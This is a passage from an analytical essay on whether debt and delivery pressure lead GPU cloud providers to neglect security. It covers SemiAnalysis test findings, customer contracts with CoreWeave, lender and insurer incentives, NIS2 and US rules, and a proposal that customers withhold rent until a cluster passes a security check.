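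The tests by Nanos and colleagues also cover a particular kind of product, managed clusters, which the provider sets up and maintains. The full tests require only four machines, while the contracts behind most of the borrowing are for thousands of machines that often serve a single customer. Some of the faults could not arise on single-customer clusters, because there is no other customer to spy on. But the large clusters also have the strictest delivery dates and the largest loans. The tests therefore mostly cover the part of the business where financing pressure is probably weakest, and little can be inferred about the rest from a lack of evidence there that this pressure harms security.

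SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in this industry. It sells subscriptions to research on the costs and capacity of GPU clouds and puts parts of some articles about them behind a paywall, and frightening findings attract readers. Scott reports that its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in the provider Fluidstack. Patel recently named Fluidstack among the companies that had broken through.

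Patel is also on friendly terms with CoreWeave, the company his firm rates highest. In CoreWeave's press release about its previous Platinum rating, he congratulated the company on its "operational maturity". CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* promotes a conversation between Patel and CoreWeave's chief technology officer. SemiAnalysis needs clusters from the companies it reviews, and those companies use its ratings in their advertising, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

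None of this shows that the ratings are biased. Fluidstack went from Gold to "Unavailable" in September despite Patel's investment. SemiAnalysis has also published the program it uses for basic version checks, and any customer can run it, so the findings about old software are fairly easy to verify. Readers have to take the testers' word for the stories about shared dashboards and the rush to hand over a cluster, because Nanos and colleagues do not name most of the providers involved.

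### What named results would make possible

SemiAnalysis did not name the providers with faults, so outsiders cannot compare the faults with each provider's debt or growth. They cannot tell, for example, whether the provider that blamed the rush had large loans, or whether the one with two-year-old software was growing fast.

SemiAnalysis could give researchers its test results under a confidentiality agreement, to avoid embarrassing anyone. For each cluster, the researchers would need to know when it opened, what faults it had, when a fix for each fault became public, and when the fault was repaired. They would then add the provider's debt payments relative to its cash, its growth over the previous year, and how long its senior engineers had run a shared cloud. Private companies would have to supply some of these figures.

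Even then, 25 providers is a small number. Suppose researchers compared twelve heavily indebted providers with twelve others and found overdue patches at nine of the first group and three of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 4% of the time. If the numbers were eight and four, chance would produce a gap at least as wide about 22% of the time, and the researchers could conclude very little. They would also have to separate the effects of debt from those of growth and inexperience, which would leave only a handful of providers in each group. They would learn more by measuring how many days late each patch was than by recording a pass or fail.

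The tests also allow few comparisons between clusters within one company, as suggested earlier for CoreWeave. They covered 32 clusters at 25 providers, so no more than seven providers can have had more than one cluster tested. Such comparisons could also mislead, because clusters at one company can differ for reasons unrelated to a shortage of money, as two environments at Azure did despite the company's wealth.

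Knowing the age of each cluster would be especially useful for distinguishing the possible causes. If haste is the main problem, wrong settings should be common in clusters opened within the past month and rarer in older ones, because engineers go back and fix them. If engineers don't know about a setting, it should be wrong just as often after a year. If financing pressure matters, then among providers with similar experience and growth, those with the strictest loan terms should take longest to fix a new cluster's settings.

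## Whether customers, lenders and regulators can offset the pressure

In the earlier example, a provider that opened a 10,000-GPU cluster two weeks before finishing its security work collected $8.4 million in rent sooner. After opening, each month it left the work undone cost it a little over $2 million in expected losses. A customer, lender or regulator that wants the work finished on time has to make opening early less profitable or postponing the work more expensive.

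### What customers can demand

*Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, assessed several leading neoclouds and found only one safe enough for customers' workloads. Wendell wrote on X in November 2026 that some "top" providers "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". That suggests the problem is ignorance more than postponed repairs, although prospective customers rarely learn which repairs a provider has put off.

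Prior infers that the exception was Nebius, because Nebius had told its shareholders that Databricks chose its platform. The inference is shaky because Nebius's letter refers to research and development, and a company might run its own experiments on a cloud it would not trust with customers' data.

Many customers lack engineers who know what to ask, as Databricks' engineers do. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues found that large enterprises rented mainly from hyperscalers and CoreWeave, and rarely from newer providers. If that is still true, the newer providers seldom have to satisfy the corporate security departments that could teach them the most.

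The leading AI labs protect themselves by taking bare metal and usually giving the operator only read-only access to its own systems, Nanos and colleagues report, and security chiefs at AI startups are starting to join contract negotiations. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI requires CoreWeave to assign enough people with enough experience to the service. On paper, this covers both overstretched and inexperienced staff, but OpenAI would struggle to prove that a team was too small.

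Another clause in the OpenAI contract is probably more useful. If OpenAI wants stricter security than the contract already requires, CoreWeave must provide it unless that is impracticable, and can charge its costs plus a profit margin. CoreWeave then earns revenue from the security work, so it has much less reason to postpone it. But the two companies first have to agree on an order, and the improvement may cover only OpenAI's machines.

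OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses. It must promptly give CoreWeave the results, most of which become CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI found a fault in a shared network, it could therefore get the fault fixed but generally could not warn other customers.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has a similar effect. Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave violates the contract or refuses reasonable requests for information about its security. But unless the law requires disclosure, CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval before it tells anyone else about a security incident involving Meta's data. Meta has good reasons to restrict disclosure, since details could help other attackers, but a startup on the same network might never hear that it was at risk.

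The contracts also differ on when CoreWeave may interrupt service for maintenance. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its network, but it generally needs OpenAI's agreement to interrupt OpenAI's service for maintenance. A customer that insists on uninterrupted service can therefore slow urgent patching.

### How much a threat to leave is worth

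When the market has no spare GPUs, a customer gains little by threatening to leave. If the customer of the 10,000-GPU cluster leaves, the machines stand idle for a week, and the next customer pays 10% more, the provider loses $4.2 million, which it recovers in ten weeks from the higher price. CoreWeave has further protection from a $6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia can buy its unsold capacity, as Prior reports.

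Customers have more influence over how a provider builds a cluster. IREN recently moved its next delivery target from the end of 2026 to as late as February 2027, partly because a customer asked for a design change. The delayed capacity should bring in more than $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day. Prior does not report whether the change concerned security, but the case shows that a large customer can get a provider to meet its technical requirements even when the delay is very expensive.

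Buyers may also become choosier. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, reports from a CoreWeave event that some buyers now care more about response times, capacity for sudden peaks and openness than about chip supply, but security is not among the priorities listed.

Publicity helps buyers who cannot run their own tests. The heads of infrastructure at OpenAI and Meta endorse the ratings in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes*, and CoreWeave lists security first among the criteria behind its top rating. Nanos and colleagues report a "positive outcome" every time they alerted a slow or hostile provider's customers and investors. That is their own judgment, but it suggests some companies respond to the people who pay them when they won't respond to a tester.

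SemiAnalysis refused one marketing team's request to remove or soften a finding and corrected only the month of the test. The request is evidence that a published fault does a provider some harm, even after its engineers have fixed it.

### What a lender stands to lose

A GPU cloud's lenders depend on its customers continuing to pay. An amendment to a CoreWeave loan, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, defines a "Contract Realization Ratio" that starts from the amounts CoreWeave has billed and received. If a customer canceled after a breach, those amounts would fall.

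How much a cancellation would hurt the lender depends on the price of renting chips. The hypothetical cluster in the first section had a coverage ratio of 1.25. If the customer leaves and a new one pays 25% more, the ratio rises to 1.63. If the new customer pays 30% less, it falls to 0.8, and the cluster's income no longer covers its debt payments. Lenders therefore have the least reason to worry about a cancellation when rents are rising.

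The August 2026 loan makes it easier for CoreWeave to replace a lost customer. CoreWeave says the loan agreement allows it to renew the original contracts when they end or rent the capacity to others, subject to certain criteria. After a breach, a new customer might still want proof that the provider had fixed the weaknesses the intruders used.

A rough calculation suggests that a lender would pay a modest amount for better security. Suppose better security lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 5.0% to 3.5%, one breach in five leads the customer to cancel, and a cancellation costs the lender 30% of the loan. The lender's expected saving is then 0.09% of the loan per year, or $900,000 on a $1 billion loan. In the earlier model, the same improvement costs the provider $4.1 million a year, so a lender that passed on its whole saving as lower interest would cover about a fifth of the cost.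 If the provider owed $5 billion, the saving would cover the full cost.

Heavy borrowing could give lenders a reason to pay for security if they could tell well-protected borrowers from badly protected ones. To do that, they would have to test the borrowers' clusters.

Credit ratings do not seem to offset the pressure to neglect security. Moody's rated CoreWeave's $8.5 billion March loan A3, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). Moody's rated the August loan Ba2, five steps lower. CoreWeave runs the clusters behind both loans, presumably with the same security team, so the gap probably reflects the customers and contract terms rather than security. CoreWeave attributes the August ratings to the collateral and the structure of the deal.

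Rating agencies count cyber risk once it has become expensive. In 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax to negative because of the continuing cost of the 2017 breach. A warning two years after a breach gives managers little reason to fix a network key beforehand.

A loan could also include its own security requirements. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, because CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a May loan omits passages that the company considers commercially harmful to publish. Even without such requirements, a lender that requires the borrower to honor its customer contracts indirectly requires the security promised in them. But the lender may learn of a violation only after the customer complains.

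Delayed-draw loans offer a better opportunity, since the lender could hold back money for the next cluster until an independent tester had passed the last one. This would counter the temptation to move engineers to new clusters before finishing the old ones. It would also avoid the threat of default, which tended to make workplaces less safe in studies of other industries.

Lenders are unlikely to require a security test for now because they are competing to lend. Investors wanted to put more money into the August loan than CoreWeave was borrowing, so a lender that insisted on a test could lose the deal to one that didn't.

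### Regulators and insurers

US and EU rules already impose some duties on GPU clouds. The main ones differ a good deal in what they require.

| Rules | Who they cover | What they require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large cloud and data center operators | Security controls; a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours | National authorities must find violations |
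| EU DORA regulation | Financial firms and, through contracts, their technology suppliers | Security terms and audit rights in important contracts | Little effect on providers without financial customers |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Disclosure within four business days of judging a breach material | No minimum level of security |
| US HIPAA rules | Companies that handle health records, including cloud suppliers | Safeguards for those records | No protection for other data |
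| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' personal data | Notice to the people affected | A stolen AI model is usually not personal data |

NIS2 comes closest to addressing the faults that testers found. Its detailed rules for cloud and data center operators cover patching, network separation and control of administrator accounts. They apply to Nebius, which is headquartered in Amsterdam, and to foreign companies that offer services in the EU.

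For the largest operators, the maximum NIS2 fine is at least 2% of worldwide yearly revenue, or about $100 million for a company with CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. But if a provider thinks it has a 5% chance of paying that much, the expected fine is $5 million, less than the $8.4 million it collects sooner by opening one cluster early. Frequent inspections could change this calculation more cheaply than larger fines.

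The United States has no general federal security standard for commercial clouds. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but this duty won't take effect until the government issues detailed rules, which it postponed in 2025. Cloud providers must pass a security review to sell to federal agencies, but a provider that rents only to AI startups can avoid it.

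*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organization RAND, looks for lessons in seven US security regimes from other dangerous industries, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. Officials and industry groups set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. The regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or enforcement.

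By that standard, the US securities rules are incomplete, since they make companies disclose breaches but set no security requirements that a regulator could check. NIS2 has requirements and penalties, but its effect depends largely on how many skilled inspectors each country employs. An inspector who accepts a certificate without looking at the network would miss many of the faults that SemiAnalysis found.

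Mitch and colleagues wrote about companies that develop AI models, but their options would also apply to companies that rent out chips. They expect mandatory government standards to provide the most security, at the highest cost to industry. Those standards would come with inspections, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would be especially useful here because an engineer inside the company knows whether a manager put off a repair, which an outside tester can't see.

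A system tied to federal contracts would bind only companies that want those contracts. Mitch and colleagues expect a voluntary industry certificate to have even weaker standards, although companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. Enforcement in their proposals starts with a plan to correct the fault and can end with a suspension. For a GPU cloud, an order not to open new clusters until it has fixed the faults in its existing ones would probably matter more than a fine.

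Under strict rules, a small provider would also spend a larger share of its revenue on audits than CoreWeave would, and some of that money might otherwise have paid for an engineer. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. For GPU clouds, the sensitivity of customers' data would be a better guide to risk than the number of employees, because a small operator can host a valuable model.

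Insurance could raise or lower security spending, depending on how premiums are set. If an insurer covered $100 million of the $400 million loss in the earlier model and charged the same premium regardless of security, the best amount for a provider with plentiful cash to spend on security would fall from $9.1 million to $7.2 million a year. An insurer that inspected the clusters and charged more for each fault could reverse this effect.

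Insurers often rely on questionnaires instead. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics maker, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multifactor login protection. The two sides agreed to void the policy. The risk of losing cover may make applicants answer more carefully, but a provider that doesn't know what a management key is can answer honestly and still be exposed. Policies also leave gaps. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, and foreign governments are among those most likely to steal AI models.

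### Making payment wait for a security check

Customers already test a new cluster's performance before accepting it. They could add a security check and start paying rent only once the provider passes. This would discourage providers from opening early more directly than a fine or an insurance premium would, because an unfinished cluster would earn nothing.

The check would need to cover the parts of the cloud that customers share as well as the customer's own machines. A tester could open a second account and try to reach the first. The tester would look for management controllers that customers can reach and list the machines visible on the InfiniBand network. The tester would also confirm that the provider had switched its network cards to the stricter mode and reinstalled the cards' software. The provider's engineers would have to explain how the design keeps customers apart, because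 a tester cannot see some faults from a customer's account.

Much of the security check is quick. Nanos and colleagues estimate that their free audit program takes a few minutes, while full performance tests take hours and reliability tests take days. A well-prepared provider could complete the security check alongside tests it had to run anyway.

Suppose the provider has two weeks of security work left on the 10,000-GPU cluster. If it finishes the work before handing over the cluster, it loses $8.4 million in rent. If it hands over the cluster unfinished and fails the test, it must do the two weeks of work and then wait another week for a new test, losing $12.6 million. If the tester misses the problem, the provider loses no rent.

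| Chance that the check finds the unfinished work | Rent lost by finishing first | Expected rent lost by handing over unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $8.4m | $0 |
| 50% | $8.4m | $6.3m |
| 90% | $8.4m | $11.3m |

If the provider considers only rent, the check has to find unfinished work at least two thirds of the time to remove the gain from handing over an unfinished cluster. The threshold drops to about half if the provider also counts its expected losses from a breach and would leave undetected work unfinished for two months. Without the extra week's wait before a repeat test, handing over an unfinished cluster would never cost the provider more rent than finishing first.

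An effective check also makes early preparation more valuable. A provider that now skips the two weeks of security work saves no time by hiring a team to automate it. Once the provider is paid only after passing the check, the same team lets it collect $8.4 million of rent earlier on every large cluster. An inexperienced provider would also learn about a missing key before its customer started using the cluster.

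The most obvious way for the check to fail is box-ticking. A customer might accept a SOC 2 report in place of a test, or look only at software versions because a program can count them. If the list of tests never changed, providers would fix only the items on it, so the tester should add a few unannounced tests. The customer should also choose the tester, because a tester who depends on the provider for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

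A cluster that passes a careful check in January may have missed several important patches by June. The customer could repeat the quick tests every month and withhold part of the rent until the provider corrects any serious fault. But withholding a tenth of the rent costs the provider only $60,000 a day. If the engineers who could fix the fault are also preparing another cluster of the same size, delaying that cluster would cost the provider $600,000 a day.

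Waivers are a bigger danger because the customer is usually in a hurry too. An AI lab whose researchers are waiting for chips may accept one missing control, especially if the risk falls mostly on other customers. The lender may also want a waiver. In the earlier example with a minimum coverage ratio of 1.35, opening the cluster more than about eight days late would breach the covenant, and a failed check would delay it by three weeks. The customer would then face pressure to accept the cluster anyway because of its financing terms.

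The contract could limit this pressure. The customer's security chief, not the team waiting for the chips, should have to approve any waiver. The waiver should expire after 30 days, and the customer should stop paying rent if the provider has not finished the repair by then. The lender could have loan repayments start when the customer accepts the cluster. The parties could also test the first few racks while technicians install the rest, to find any design fault before it delays the whole cluster.

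Prepayments weaken a customer's threat to withhold rent, although the customer can still withhold whatever it hasn't prepaid. Scott reports that more than 90% of the value of the contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 was in deals with some prepayment. In IREN's contract with Microsoft, the prepayment was 20%, so the other 80% could depend on a security check. A customer that pays more in advance would need a right to a refund or service credits if the provider fails the check.

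In a seller's market, many providers would refuse such a clause without compensation. Suppose the customer offers 1% more rent. On the 10,000-GPU cluster, that is worth about $2.2 million a year to a provider that passes the first time, whereas one that fails loses $12.6 million before it earns anything. A provider that knows its clusters are sound should accept, so a refusal suggests, before the contract is signed, that the provider doubts its clusters would pass. Acceptance doesn't prove they are sound, because an overconfident novice might also accept.
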